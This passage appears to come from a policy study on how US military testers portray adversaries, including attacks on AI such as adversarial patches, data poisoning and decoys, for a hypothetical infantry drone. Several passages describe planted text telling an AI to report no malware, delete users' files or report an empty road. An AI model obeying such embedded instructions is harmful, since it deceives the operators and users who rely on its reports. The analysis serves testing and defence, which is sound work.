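In the adversarial assessment that follows, the unit under attack includes its usual operators and the people who would defend its networks in the field. Observers record how long the defenders take to notice and contain each intrusion and to restore what the unit lost. They also measure the effect on the mission, using the same measures as the rest of the operational test if possible. For the drone, that could be the share of the other company's trucks that the infantry finds with and without the red team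 on its network.

A red team has a few weeks at most, while a real enemy may have years, so the test office allows some shortcuts. Under DOT&E's 2014 procedures, the team may use findings from the first phase if it has no chance to do its own reconnaissance. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity Operational Test and Evaluation Priorities and Improvements* (2016) says that test agencies should either extend the schedule or obtain appropriate credentials from the system's own administrators, because years of testing had shown that a determined attacker with enough time will get hold of somebody's login. Nobody has to show that a particular enemy has stolen a password for this ground station. The office assumes that any capable enemy would eventually steal one, and it would rather use the available days to find out what happens next.

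The two phases have outlasted the memorandum that created them. The test office's *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook*, from early 2025, is built around them. OPTEVFOR, the Navy's test agency, also uses them in the cyber handbook it issued in October 2025.

In June 2023, staff of the Pentagon's developmental and operational test offices presented a planned joint policy on cyber testing that was broader, according to webinar slides published by CSIAC (2023), a Defense Department center for cybersecurity information. The policy would have linked testing by contractors and by developmental, live fire and operational testers, with a companion guide to follow.

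Since then, operational and developmental testing have received separate guidance. Manual 5000.99 and the 2025 guidebook cover operational testing. Developmental testing got its own manual in February 2026, in which the Department of War encourages shared test events but states that developmental cyber testing does not replace operational testing. The change record in the Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), dated March 5, refers to that manual and to version 3.1 of a guidebook for developmental testing. No joint guide seems to have replaced the operational guidebook, so red teams and test agencies probably still work from the 2025 text.

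### What a red team portrays

Under the guidebook, the plan for an adversarial assessment describes the validated threat that the red team will portray. The rule for jammers is similar, but a jammer's description gives its power and frequency, while a cyber adversary's gives its skill level, goals, and habits.

The attacker's skill level is the simplest part to set, since testers in effect have only one option. DOT&E's 2018 guide has programs describe their cyber threat in their master plans and advises that "an advanced cyber threat is appropriate for all systems." The 2025 guidebook takes the same position. For hardware, by contrast, the threat report determines which missile or jammer a system should face. A payroll system and a nuclear bomber both get the advanced cyber adversary, presumably because a capable enemy can attack either one over a network with few resources, and because the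 Army would learn very little about how a system would do in a war by testing it only against amateurs.

A red team can't always perform at the level the plan specifies. In an older annual report, DOT&E complained that realistic exercises against red teams portraying advanced adversaries were still not routine, although the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs had ordered them in 2011. The office was also concerned about the gap between the abilities of red teams and those of advanced enemies, since an incomplete portrayal can give commanders false confidence. Jammers can also fall short of the threat, but testers can measure missing power more easily than a missing skill, which may go undetected.

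For an attacker's habits, the guidebook points testers to ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. The catalogue sorts intruders' actions by purpose, such as getting in, staying hidden or stealing data, and lists the known techniques for each, along with hacking groups that have used them. A test planner can pick a group that works for a likely enemy, look up its techniques, and have the red team use them. Afterwards, the defenders can see which techniques they caught.

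MITRE builds its ATT&CK catalogue from reports of real intrusions, so it gives cyber testers evidence of what attackers do, much as a captured missile shows a weapons engineer what the enemy fires. MITRE adds a technique after someone has caught an intruder using it, so a red team that kept strictly to the list would portray only the enemy's past methods. ATT&CK also covers intrusions into computers and networks, so it has no entry for physical deception such as painting a truck to fool an image classifier.

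Free play makes up for some of this. During these periods the red team drops the script and follows whatever openings it finds, as an enemy would. In 2016, DOT&E similarly told test agencies that an adversarial assessment should always leave room for "the discovery of additional threat vectors". It also wanted teams to start with attacks that are hard to detect and move on to more obvious ones, so that the test would show how skilled an attacker must be to avoid detection. If the team starts with obvious attacks, the defenders stay alert for the rest of the week and the test can't show this.

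White cards stand in for attacks that the team can't carry out. DOT&E's 2014 procedures allow them when the system is too fragile or too important to attack, or when the red team has failed to get in but the testers still want to see how the unit reacts to an intrusion. An umpire might hand the drone company's commander a card saying that an intruder took over the ground station at 10:15. Observers would then time how long the company takes to switch to a spare. The card tests the company's response but provides no evidence about whether an enemy could take over the ground station. DOT&E wanted white cards used "only when necessary" and had observers record each card and when it was issued.

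Each service has its own way of getting the threat to the testers. The Army uses the Threat Test Support Package, which describes the enemy that one test should portray, including the enemy's equipment and how he fights. The Department of the Army's *Intelligence Support to Capability Development* (2007) sets a standard format for it. The package links the program's threat report to the handful of soldiers and surrogates that will be on the range in a particular week. Anyone who wanted painted trucks in the drone's test would have to get them into this document or persuade the red team to add them on its own initiative.

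In the Air Force, the program analyst's Adversary Cyber Threat Assessment can serve a similar purpose for cyber tests, but a red team that relied on it alone would have trouble proving that the threat was validated.

### How the rule loosened

Nobody compares a red team with enemy hackers the way engineers compare two jammers. The National Security Agency's certification is a judgment about the team and does not mean that the team resembles a Russian or Chinese unit on a given day. If a red team gets into the ground station by a route that no enemy has used, testers have no equivalent of the square-root calculation to correct the result. They can say that the route exists and how hard it was to use, but whether an enemy would find it is a matter of opinion.

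In its 2014 procedures, DOT&E still tried to hold cyber tests to the older standard. It defined the adversarial assessment as a test of whether a unit can do its job under "validated and representative cyber threat activity". The test plan had to identify the specific threats the team would portray. DOT&E's checklists for planners covered whether the intelligence community had validated the cyber threat and whether the team would portray it. DOT&E also said it would judge a test's adequacy by whether the test agency had followed these procedures.

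The same document leaves the team some freedom, though. The team was to use several ways in, "consistent with the validated threat", and an attack can be consistent with a description of an enemy without appearing in it. If the threat report says that a foreign service has expert hackers who target American radio links, then a new trick against the drone's radio link is consistent with it. Planners were to consider the enemy's intent and possible ways in, which restricts the team much less than a list of approved attacks would. The team was also supposed to fully exploit any weaknesses it found.

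By 2016 DOT&E was asking for attacks based on what might work. Military aircraft and vehicles pass data between their parts over internal wiring that doesn't use internet protocols, and DOT&E described testers' ability to attack it as "rudimentary". It told the test agencies to develop methods for attacking this wiring, and for attacks that arrive by radio, radar or sonar, because the systems were potentially vulnerable and the risk was growing. It also thought adversaries were likely to write custom attacks for the specialized software in critical systems. Its memorandum cites no intelligence report of an enemy who had done any of this, although such reports may well have existed in classified form, and one of DOT&E's references was secret.

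This is the closest precedent for the painted roof. The office saw a way into military systems that testers couldn't yet use, and asked for the tools to do so. Its list of ways in includes radar and sonar, but not cameras, and the office was thinking only of malicious data that enters a computer through a sensor.

DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018) replaced the 2014 document and absorbed the 2016 one. The office's accompanying guide defines the adversarial assessment by the effects of "threat-representative cyber activity" on a unit's missions, and the definition no longer includes the word "validated." DOT&E still has planners cite the latest cyber assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency and any threat documents that the service has validated for the system. Planners therefore still drew on intelligence, but the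 team's activity only had to be representative of the threat it described.

Under the guide, programs also list the attack tools their cyber teams lack and will have to develop, and budget for them. This may matter as much as the definitions, because a red team that has never built a tool for some kind of attack will not use that attack in the test, even if the threat report describes it.

In December 2024, the Department of Defense replaced its 2018 procedures with Manual 5000.99, which restored the word "validated" by requiring tests to represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". The pairing comes from ordinary military planning, in which staffs prepare for both what the enemy will probably do and what would do the most harm. Requiring both keeps testers from choosing only the easier one. If an enemy usually jams a drone from long range but could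 occasionally hunt its operators with artillery, the test should include both attacks.

This resembles the 2014 requirement, except that a course of action now has to be validated instead of the cyber threat. In military usage, a course of action is a broad plan for achieving something, such as moving a truck column to the river at night without being seen. An intelligence center could validate that plan for almost any army without knowing what the crews put on the truck roofs.

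Other passages in the manual also suggest that the list of threats is not meant to be closed. Operational testers are to use "known and newly discovered" vulnerabilities when they try to degrade a unit's mission, and a vulnerability that a red team has just discovered can't be in an earlier threat report. The examples under the phrase on courses of action end with an open category for other "operationally relevant and representative threats". However, that category falls under the word "validated", so a strict reader could hold that it includes only validated threats of other kinds.

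The drafting is too loose to carry much weight. The same list of ways to represent the adversary includes "cyber defenders", who are on the American side, so it seems to be a list of everything a realistic test needs, placed under a heading about the enemy. Its wording can't settle a dispute over a painted truck, because the drafters probably didn't have one in mind.

The program manager and the red team can therefore both cite the manual. The manager would read "courses of action" narrowly, so that hiding from a detection model with a painted pattern is a separate course of action and needs its own validation. For the red team, the course of action is getting the trucks past the drone, and paint is one technique for doing that, just as a stolen password is one technique for getting into a ground station. The red team's reading fits ten years of practice in cyber testing better, but it is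 weaker under Instruction 5000.86, whose validation requirement has no exception for techniques. It also depends on the people involved regarding paint as the red team's business, even though the red team's certification, tools and catalogue of techniques are all about computers.

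## What is publicly known about adversaries' ability to attack AI

A report that an enemy paints patterns on trucks to fool detection models would settle most of the argument between the program manager and the red team. The drone program's analyst would look for evidence of the three parts of the official definition of a threat: intent, capability and opportunity. Public sources document intent best, at least for China. The evidence on capability is mostly indirect, and it points to camouflage and decoys more than to patterns that engineers compute to fool a particular model. Classified assessments may hold more evidence, and an analyst with a clearance would start with them.

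### The official assessments

The *Annual Threat Assessment* that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March is the agencies' main public account of the dangers they see. Its passage on AI covers what AI does for its users. Armies have used AI in recent wars to help choose targets and speed up decisions, and it could help them design weapons, run cyber operations and give uncrewed vehicles more autonomy. The agencies call China the most capable competitor and write that it aims to displace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. These are AI-based threats, or developments that could lead to them. The assessment does not mention evasion, data poisoning or extraction. It warns that people must engineer military AI carefully before deploying it broadly, but the concern is that machines might act on their own, not that an enemy might tamper with them.

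The omission proves little, because the agencies concentrated on the most serious threats of the next year, while testers are supposed to consider the enemy a system will face ten years after the first units get it. The agencies also had to cover fentanyl, migration, terrorism and the Arctic in the same 34 pages, and they offer policymakers further information in a classified setting. But a program manager who searched the document for support would find plenty about enemy AI and nothing about painted trucks. Press coverage wouldn't help the red team either. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) highlighted AI's use in combat and its economic importance.

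According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, remotely operated and autonomous weapons have sped up adaptation in Ukraine so much that each side develops new measures and countermeasures within weeks. If the drone's adversaries adapt as fast, a threat module updated every two years can describe the kinds of tricks they use but will usually miss the current one.

The Pentagon judged in its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), that Beijing has been catching up in generative AI, which produces text and images, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). This is evidence about building models, and it bears on attacking them only because the skills overlap. Someone who can train a good detector can also train a copy of someone else's and look for inputs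 that fool it.

Procurement records support the same inference. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of public requests for proposals that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), issued in 2023 and 2024. They looked for AI that the PLA wants for command, communications, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting, which are uses of AI rather than attacks on it. But an army that buys models for finding vehicles in video can also practice attacking them, and its engineers will learn what makes a detector miss a truck by trying to prevent their own from missing one.

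### What Chinese military writers want to do

The best public evidence that adversaries intend to attack AI is Chinese writing on "counter-AI warfare", which Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) summarizes. In May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued that the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

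Attacks on data include feeding the enemy junk or corrupted examples and changing how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors, with coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's profile and engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak points. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centers to electromagnetic noise meant to use up the enemy's processing capacity. A more technical 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks on machine-learning models. Other PLA analysts urge planners to test how an enemy's algorithms reach decisions, which is similar to what the Defense Department calls interrogation.

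The list of methods in Chinese military writing nearly matches the one in the Defense Department's AI testing manual, and an analyst could cite it as evidence of intent with little risk of contradiction. But newspaper articles and studies don't show that anyone in the PLA has been ordered to use these methods or has planted a backdoor. The Defense One account is also a selection from a large literature, made by American writers who want the United States to do more red teaming.

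Training gives somewhat stronger evidence, since it shows what units have practiced. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the defending force scattered decoy guns and imitations of units' signatures around the range. The attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting picked out the decoys, and the attackers gave away their own positions by firing at them. By the end of the exercise, they had lost more than half of their firing units. The defenders had fooled a targeting process that included AI, though a good inflatable gun would probably also have fooled soldiers with binoculars. It is unclear from the account whether the defenders fooled the model, the soldiers reading its output, or both.

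Several of the other examples are about resisting deception. A Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023 so that its pilots would learn to tell them apart. A 2024 study worked out how an underwater drone could ignore acoustic decoys. In April 2025 *PLA Daily* warned commanders against relying too much on AI and recommended adding deception to simulations. These efforts are indirect evidence that the Chinese military takes attacks on AI seriously as a method, because they show that it expects enemies to attack its own.

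Chinese companies also sell the materials. According to Defense One, Huaqin Technology markets camouflage that hides a vehicle from radar, infrared and cameras at once, and JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. None of these products requires machine-learning expertise, and most would exist even without object detectors. Under the Defense Department's wide definition of evasion, though, a net hung to defeat a drone's model would count as an attack on AI. An analyst who uses that definition can easily document capability, but one who counts only computed patterns has much less evidence. The closest product on the market is probably RealSafe, which automatically builds test cases meant to fool a model. The Chinese company RealAI sells it as a defensive tool. The United States funds comparable work, such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's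 GARD program on making models harder to fool, so the existence of such a tool is weak evidence of how its owner plans to use it.

The public evidence on Russia is thinner. The U.S. Intelligence Community lists cyberattacks, disinformation, sabotage, military intimidation and manipulation of energy markets among the tools that Russia uses short of open war, but not attacks on AI models. Russia has had more reason than most countries to learn how to hide vehicles from drones, because it is fighting the war in which the agencies see countermeasures change within weeks. In the best-documented case linking Russian intelligence to machine learning, the Russians used the technology rather than attacked it.

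### Counting the incidents in ATLAS

That case appears in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE labels each case study an incident if a real attacker carried it out, or an exercise if researchers or a red team did it to show that they could. In the July 2026 release, case studies 12 to 49 cover events from 2020 to January 2026. MITRE labels 11 of these 38 as incidents and 27 as exercises.

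Readers often miss the distinction between real-world attacks and demonstrations. EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, describes all 57 case studies in the catalogue as real-world, although at least 27 were demonstrations. The total also goes out of date quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 33 for September 2025, and MITRE (2026) has since worked to publish new reports faster.

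Even the 11 incidents overstate the evidence. Sorted by the NIST taxonomy's distinction between attacks on AI and ordinary break-ins, with AI-based threats kept apart, they look like this:

| Start or report date | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | A fraudster passed an identity check with forged licenses and wigs | Attack on AI, loosely |
| December 2022 | Attackers slipped a malicious package into PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI | Ordinary cyberattack |
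| December 2022 | Phishing sites altered brand logos to get past an image classifier | Attack on AI |
| September 2023 | Attackers hijacked exposed computers that run AI workloads | Ordinary cyberattack |
| May 2024 | Criminals used stolen logins to get access to language models | Ordinary cyberattack |
| October 2024 | A criminal group sold a tool that makes fake faces for identity checks | Attack on AI, with AI |
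| February 2025 | Attackers hid malware in model files on a public site | Ordinary cyberattack |
| June 2025 | A malware prototype carried text meant to mislead AI malware detectors | Attack on AI |
| June 2025 | Russian hackers used malware that has a language model write its commands | AI-based threat |
| July 2025 | Spies used an OpenAI service as a hidden channel to their malware | AI-based threat |
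| July 2025 | An intruder planted instructions for a coding assistant to delete users' files | AI-based threat |

Four of the 11 cases are attacks on AI, and the one involving wigs barely qualifies. The man used stolen names with photographs of himself, so the system correctly matched the face on his license to his selfie but didn't detect that the license was forged. He filed at least 180 false claims and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

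The phishing sites are a better example. The hand-edited logos fooled the model that looked for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the same product flagged the pages. The drone's operator might similarly notice a truck that the model missed, but the department is buying the model so that the operator doesn't have to watch everything. The malware prototype contained a written instruction telling any AI that read the code to report no malware. Researchers at the security company Check Point tried it on several models, and it did not work.

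Only one of the 11 incidents involves a named state service. In July 2025 Ukrainian authorities reported new malware called LAMEHUG, aimed at the country's security and defense sector, and attributed it to APT28, a Russian state-backed hacking group. The malware sends requests to a language model and runs the commands the model writes. It collects files and sends them out. It is a clear example of an AI-based threat, because it works without any Ukrainian model failing.

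MITRE lists the attacker as unknown in seven of the 11 incidents, which makes them little help to a defense analyst who must show that a particular enemy has a capability. The catalogue also depends on who reports incidents. Ten of the reports came from companies or software projects, mostly security firms describing attacks on commercial products, and one came from Ukraine's computer emergency team. Armies rarely publish how an enemy fooled their equipment, so a catalogue like this would probably contain no battlefield cases even if many had occurred.

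Some companies also prefer to report in private. MITRE (2024) set up a channel, modeled on a similar one in aviation, through which trusted contributors exchange anonymized accounts of AI incidents. The channel presumably keeps contributors better informed but also causes public counts to understate the number of incidents.

An analyst can still learn from the 27 exercises, mainly about an enemy's opportunities to attack. In one, researchers from Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions studied ten popular image and text collections that consist of lists of web addresses. For all ten, they could have bought enough expired addresses to replace pictures or text and poison a model trained on the result. In another, the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed storage sites for software, which held more than 1,000 AI models. About 70 percent of the sites let strangers change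 the contents. If the drone's contractor trains partly on public data or keeps its model on a badly configured server, an enemy could use the same openings. The exercises can't show whether any enemy has tried.

Many attacks depend on openings of this kind. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Cyber defense can protect against poisoning and model theft, which require access to the contractor's data or computers, but not against painted patterns, which reach the model through the drone's own camera.

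### RAND's Jeep in the desert

The most useful public study for military purposes is still *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined American forces using AI to search for a valuable enemy asset in camera images, radar images and intercepted communications, and asked whether the enemy could hide it by attacking the AI. They concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

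Researchers first tested on a computer how much an attacker has to know. They trained a small neural network to sort tiny photographs into categories, which it did with 73 percent accuracy, and then altered the photographs slightly to mislead it. An attacker with complete knowledge of the network cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data had to develop the alterations on a substitute network, in the hope that they would also mislead the original, and still cut its accuracy to 18 percent.

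| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the learned parameters | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues advise the department to protect its training data and model parameters. The advice is sensible, but secrecy seems to help only a little in their results, since the gap between the best-informed and worst-informed attackers is ten points out of 65. They warn that these results come from one simple model and may vary from case to case. The attacker in their tests could also change every pixel directly, which nobody can do to a drone's camera from the ground.

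The outdoor experiment is much closer to the running example. The team attached colorful printed patches to a Jeep and drove it through brush and open desert while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. Three detection models, each trained on different overhead images, searched the video. The team designed the patches with full knowledge of the models, which gave the attacker an advantage. When the team added the patches to the images digitally, detection fell nearly to zero. Printed patches worked much less well. At around 100 feet they caused the models to detect one Jeep as two objects, and above that height they stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

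From this the team concluded that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch. They call it infeasible for a moving vehicle to carry patches on its roof or in its camouflage paint. A program manager could quote these conclusions as strong support for an argument against the painted truck.

The conclusion is strongest for aircraft filming from 25,000 feet, the study's main case. An infantry drone flies much lower. The pattern's effect also depends on how many pixels it fills, which is only partly determined by height. A camera with twice the detail in each direction should show the same pattern from about 200 feet, and one with four times the detail from about 400. A better camera therefore makes the truck easier for the model to find, but it also makes the pattern more effective. The team's remedy is to run the detector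 on each image at several sizes, because a pattern that fools it at one size is very unlikely to fool it at all of them.

They also argue that a patch wouldn't hide a vehicle for long even if it nearly always worked. At about 30 frames of video a second, a patch that fools the model in 99 percent of frames would still let it detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, and software can join those detections into a track.

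This is right as an average, but how long a truck stays hidden depends on how the failures are spread across the frames. Suppose the truck needs 20 seconds to cross a gap, which is 600 frames. If each frame were an independent draw, the chance of crossing unseen would be 0.99 to the power of 600, or about 0.2 percent. But neighboring frames are taken from nearly the same angle in the same light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If the patch worked in all 600 frames or in none, the chance would be 99 percent. The true figure lies between these, and only a test with the actual drone, moving as its operators fly it, could measure it.

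The team also tested radar imagery, which works at night and through vegetation. When they simulated a metal reflector one foot wide on each vehicle, the model's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57 percent to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score returned to 56. They judged reflectors a poor way to hide vehicles, since each one also shows up as a bright spot that invites a closer look. The retraining result is encouraging, but this defense depends on somebody having noticed the reflectors.

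In one study of attacks on intercepted speech, simple methods worked better than a carefully computed one. A model identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. A computed distortion that people can't hear reduced its accuracy to 70 percent. Adding static reduced it to 56 percent, and slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate, which listeners don't notice either, reduced it to 32 percent. The computed attack also had no added effect when the team sent clips over an actual radio, because the noise made the transcription software fail on altered and unaltered clips alike.

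The study's most important finding for testers is that an enemy can usually get the same effect more cheaply without any mathematics. This is a reason not to spend a test budget on exotic patterns, but the model still needs testing because the cheaper methods also make it fail.

### Since 2022

The study's general judgment has held up reasonably well. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, an August 2025 survey, repeats that attacks from academic papers are often far from operational conditions and may fail in real situations. It adds that an attacker with access to the computers will often find it more practical to hack the AI part of a system than to fool it mathematically. This isn't independent confirmation, though, because the RAND study is one of the two works the survey cites for the point about real situations.

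Zhang and colleagues expected some of their conclusions to become outdated, particularly those about audio. A newer audio attack, FAKEBOB, required only the ability to query a model. It succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of trials when the audio was played through the air, but these trials took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

The study's assessment of the engineering work is probably also out of date. An attacker with little information has to collect and label images, train a stand-in model and write the attack. Russian hackers already use a language model to write commands during operations, and the same sort of model can write much of the code for designing a patch. A language model can't photograph American-looking terrain from the right height or test whether the paint survives a week of mud, so the fieldwork is as slow as before.

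The biggest limit on the RAND study was its scope. It covered attacks that hide things and left decoys, which make a model see things that aren't there, for later work. But the best-documented Chinese practice is the use of decoys. The exercise at Zhurihe depended on them, and Chinese companies advertise them. A manager can therefore fairly cite the study to show that a computed pattern on a truck is hard to use successfully, but not to show that the drone's model is safe from an enemy who parks thirty inflatable trucks in a field. Intelligence analysts have also tracked decoys for decades, unlike computed patterns, so a validated description of an enemy's decoys is an ordinary thing to ask for.

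### Why there is so little to collect

An attack on AI is hard to assess from outside because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, adversarial attacks are specific to a model. If an American agency obtained the file with an enemy's paint pattern, its analysts could not judge the pattern by looking at it, as they could a warhead. They would have to print it, photograph it from the air and run the pictures through the American drone's own model, which belongs to the program office or its contractor. The enemy may not know how well the pattern works either until a drone flies over. To estimate an enemy's capability, analysts would therefore need to know what the enemy knows about the American model, which is a hard counterintelligence question.

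Preparing an attack on AI leaves few traces. Developing a missile requires a factory, a test range and a launch that satellites can detect, whereas an engineer designing an adversarial patch needs a computer, public images and somewhere to fly a small drone, all of which have innocent uses. MITRE notes that some preparatory work, such as training a stand-in model, is difficult to defend against because attackers can do it offline. Working offline also makes the preparation difficult to observe.

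The methods are public, too. Researchers published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks between 2013 and 2020, according to Zhang and colleagues, and many come with working code. A report that another country had learned to fool a detector would be valuable intelligence if only one country's laboratories knew how. But because the research is public, an analyst who finds a Chinese military university publishing on the subject learns little more than that its staff follow the same research as everyone else. Nearly every country with a computer science department looks capable by this measure, so the evidence no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones from the rest.

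Even a successful attack may go unnoticed. In describing how an army would respond to an attack on its AI, the RAND team estimated that a software update would take hours and developing countermeasures would take days to weeks, but they gave no estimate for how long it would take to notice the attack. They wrote that this "depends on luck", on how often somebody spot-checks the results, and on statistical alarms. A drone operator knows at once when a jammer cuts the link, but when the model fails to draw a box around a truck, nothing appears on the screen, and the company may never learn that a truck was there. If it does, the soldiers will probably blame the light, the dust or the contractor, so analysts will have no report of an attack to read.

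Poisoning depends on secrecy, since a backdoor is worthless once the developers discover it. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that the United States should poison adversaries' training data under the law that governs covert action. It is a proposal, not evidence that anyone is doing this. But if an American military author finds the idea attractive, foreign planners have probably thought of it too, and they would classify it just as tightly.

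Defenders also withhold some information about weaknesses in AI. CSET (2023), a research center at Georgetown University, brought experts together in July 2022 to discuss how these weaknesses compare with ordinary software flaws and the barriers to sharing accurate information about them. A contractor who finds that mud on a roof defeats its model has commercial reasons not to tell a rival, and the program office has reasons to keep it from the enemy. The intelligence center that must decide whether an attack is plausible could therefore easily be the last to learn of the weakness.

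Classified sources could fill part of the gap. An agency might have a PLA test report, a captured Russian manual, or a recording of engineers discussing which drones their paint works against, but outsiders can't tell how much of this material exists. Such sources are probably better at revealing a program with a budget and staff than an improvised tactic, such as a tank battalion hanging scrap metal on its vehicles' roofs because drones seem to miss the ones that have it. The earliest American evidence of such a tactic might well be the drone's own video, if someone reviews it for vehicles the drone failed to mark.

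## Where attacks on AI enter the tests and where they drop out

If the first evidence that an enemy can fool the drone's model appears in the drone's own wartime video, it comes years too late for the operational test. To find the weakness earlier, testers would have to try the attack before anyone has reported an enemy using it. On one reading, the department's AI testing manual already requires this.

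### What the AI manual requires

In Manual 5000.101, DoD requires live fire testing of AI-enabled systems to "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". The sentence has no condition about intelligence, and the phrase "validated threat" appears nowhere in the manual. Other passages also bear on attacks, with varying force:

| Part of the manual | What testers do | Force |
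|---|---|---|
| Live fire testing | Include the five items above | Must |
| Live fire testing | Consider the larger attack surface of the data, model and sensors | Must |
| Test plans | Account for conditions that push the system outside its limits, such as malicious data poisoning | Must |
| Test methods | Evaluate the model, for example for robustness to adversarial inputs | Will |
| Tests of the model by itself | Track how the model performs under adversarial attack | May |

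The first requirement is the strongest, but it is easy to satisfy on paper. The glossary defines interrogation, extraction and evasion so loosely that a planner could claim to have covered all three with normal use of the drone and a few camouflage nets, before anyone had designed an attack. DoD also doesn't specify how many attacks to try, how much the attacker should know about the model, or what result counts as a failure.

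The term "counter-AI techniques" is ambiguous. Chinese military writers use "counter-AI warfare" for attacks on an enemy's AI, which would make the term a general heading for the other four items. But DefenseScoop (2025), reporting on the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, used "counter-AI strategies" for ways to defend against adversaries' advanced AI. A planner using that meaning would test the drone against the enemy's AI interceptor. The Chinese meaning fits a list that includes data poisoning much better, but the manual doesn't specify which meaning applies.

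DoD has a sensible reason for making tests of the model by itself optional. Soldiers use the whole drone, and a pattern that fools the model on a computer may fail outdoors, as RAND's printed patches mostly did. But a team can practically try hundreds of patterns only in the laboratory, and a team that skips that step will have only two or three guesses to test at the range.

The AI manual does not apply to generative AI, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DoD plans to add both when it has mature ways of testing them. Suppose the contractor puts a language model in the ground station to summarize each flight, and the enemy paints a sentence on a truck's roof instructing any AI that reads it to report an empty road. The manual doesn't cover the language model, so it wouldn't require anyone to test this attack even if an intelligence center had validated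 it.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. It advises government teams that test systems during development and encourages them to get involved while the model is still being built. Early involvement probably helps most against poisoning, because a tester who is there while the contractor is buying photographs can ask where each batch came from. By the time of the operational test, the model has already learned from any orange squares in the photographs.

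The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, and its published text shows no amendments, but it may soon change. The operational test office, DOT&E, announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) that it would "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy, guidance and manuals as part of a wider effort to buy weapons faster.

### What the survivability manual adds

A program manager who wanted to leave out the painted roof would point to the words just before the list of attacks. Live fire testing of AI must also follow the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99, on survivability. The manual requires testers to use the intelligence community's latest knowledge, portray threats that are "operationally representative and relevant" during the system's expected life, and represent the enemy's validated courses of action.

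The relevance requirement applies to all testing under the manual. The word "validated" appears in the paragraph on operational tests, while the paragraph on live fire testing calls for "emulated adversaries and capabilities". The live fire paragraph also provides for cooperative tests, which can identify new vulnerabilities as well as exploit predicted ones.

Since the AI manual lists its five items under live fire testing, a team can apparently attack the drone's model in a cooperative test without a validated threat. The dispute starts when the team wants to make the same attack while playing the enemy in a mission with the infantry company. That mission would show how much the weakness matters, because a cooperative test can establish that the model misses painted trucks but not whether the soldiers notice them anyway.

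Under the manual, a test plan must describe the threats that the team will portray, including their validation and accreditation "as applicable". The instruction to describe the validation of jamming and other electronic attacks does not include that qualifier. The drafters probably expected that some threats would have no validation to describe, though the difference could be an editing accident.

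Other passages help the program manager. In a table of attack surfaces that are changing quickly, planners are to "consider" attacks on AI and its data, such as poisoning, but to "evaluate" software, firmware and hardware in supply chains. A planning group could satisfy "consider" by discussing poisoning and deciding not to test it. The same table allows commercial threat information as "cueing for collaboration with the Intelligence Community". That line concerns connections to other government agencies, so it may not apply to a painted truck. If it does, the drone's analyst could take a published patch experiment to an intelligence center as a reason to look into the subject, but not directly to the test team as a threat. Almost all the public evidence on attacks on AI comes from companies and universities, so nearly all of it would need an intelligence assessment first.

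The same Director approved both manuals, and they took effect on the same day, so the dates don't settle which one prevails. Lawyers usually prefer a specific rule to a general one, which favors the AI manual's "must" over the survivability manual's "consider". For systems on the oversight list, the Director has to approve any exception to either manual, so a program manager who wanted to drop evasion altogether would need the Director's agreement. Neither manual gives the Director that role for a small drone that isn't on the list.

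### The painted roof goes through the procedure

Suppose the Army follows both manuals in good faith, and a red team member proposes painting the truck roofs at the start. Suppose also that the program's analyst finds modules on jammers and small arms in the Defense Intelligence Agency's library but nothing on fooling detection models. The threat report, if the drone has one, will leave out painted roofs. The validation system causes this omission, because no center has written an assessment of such attacks.

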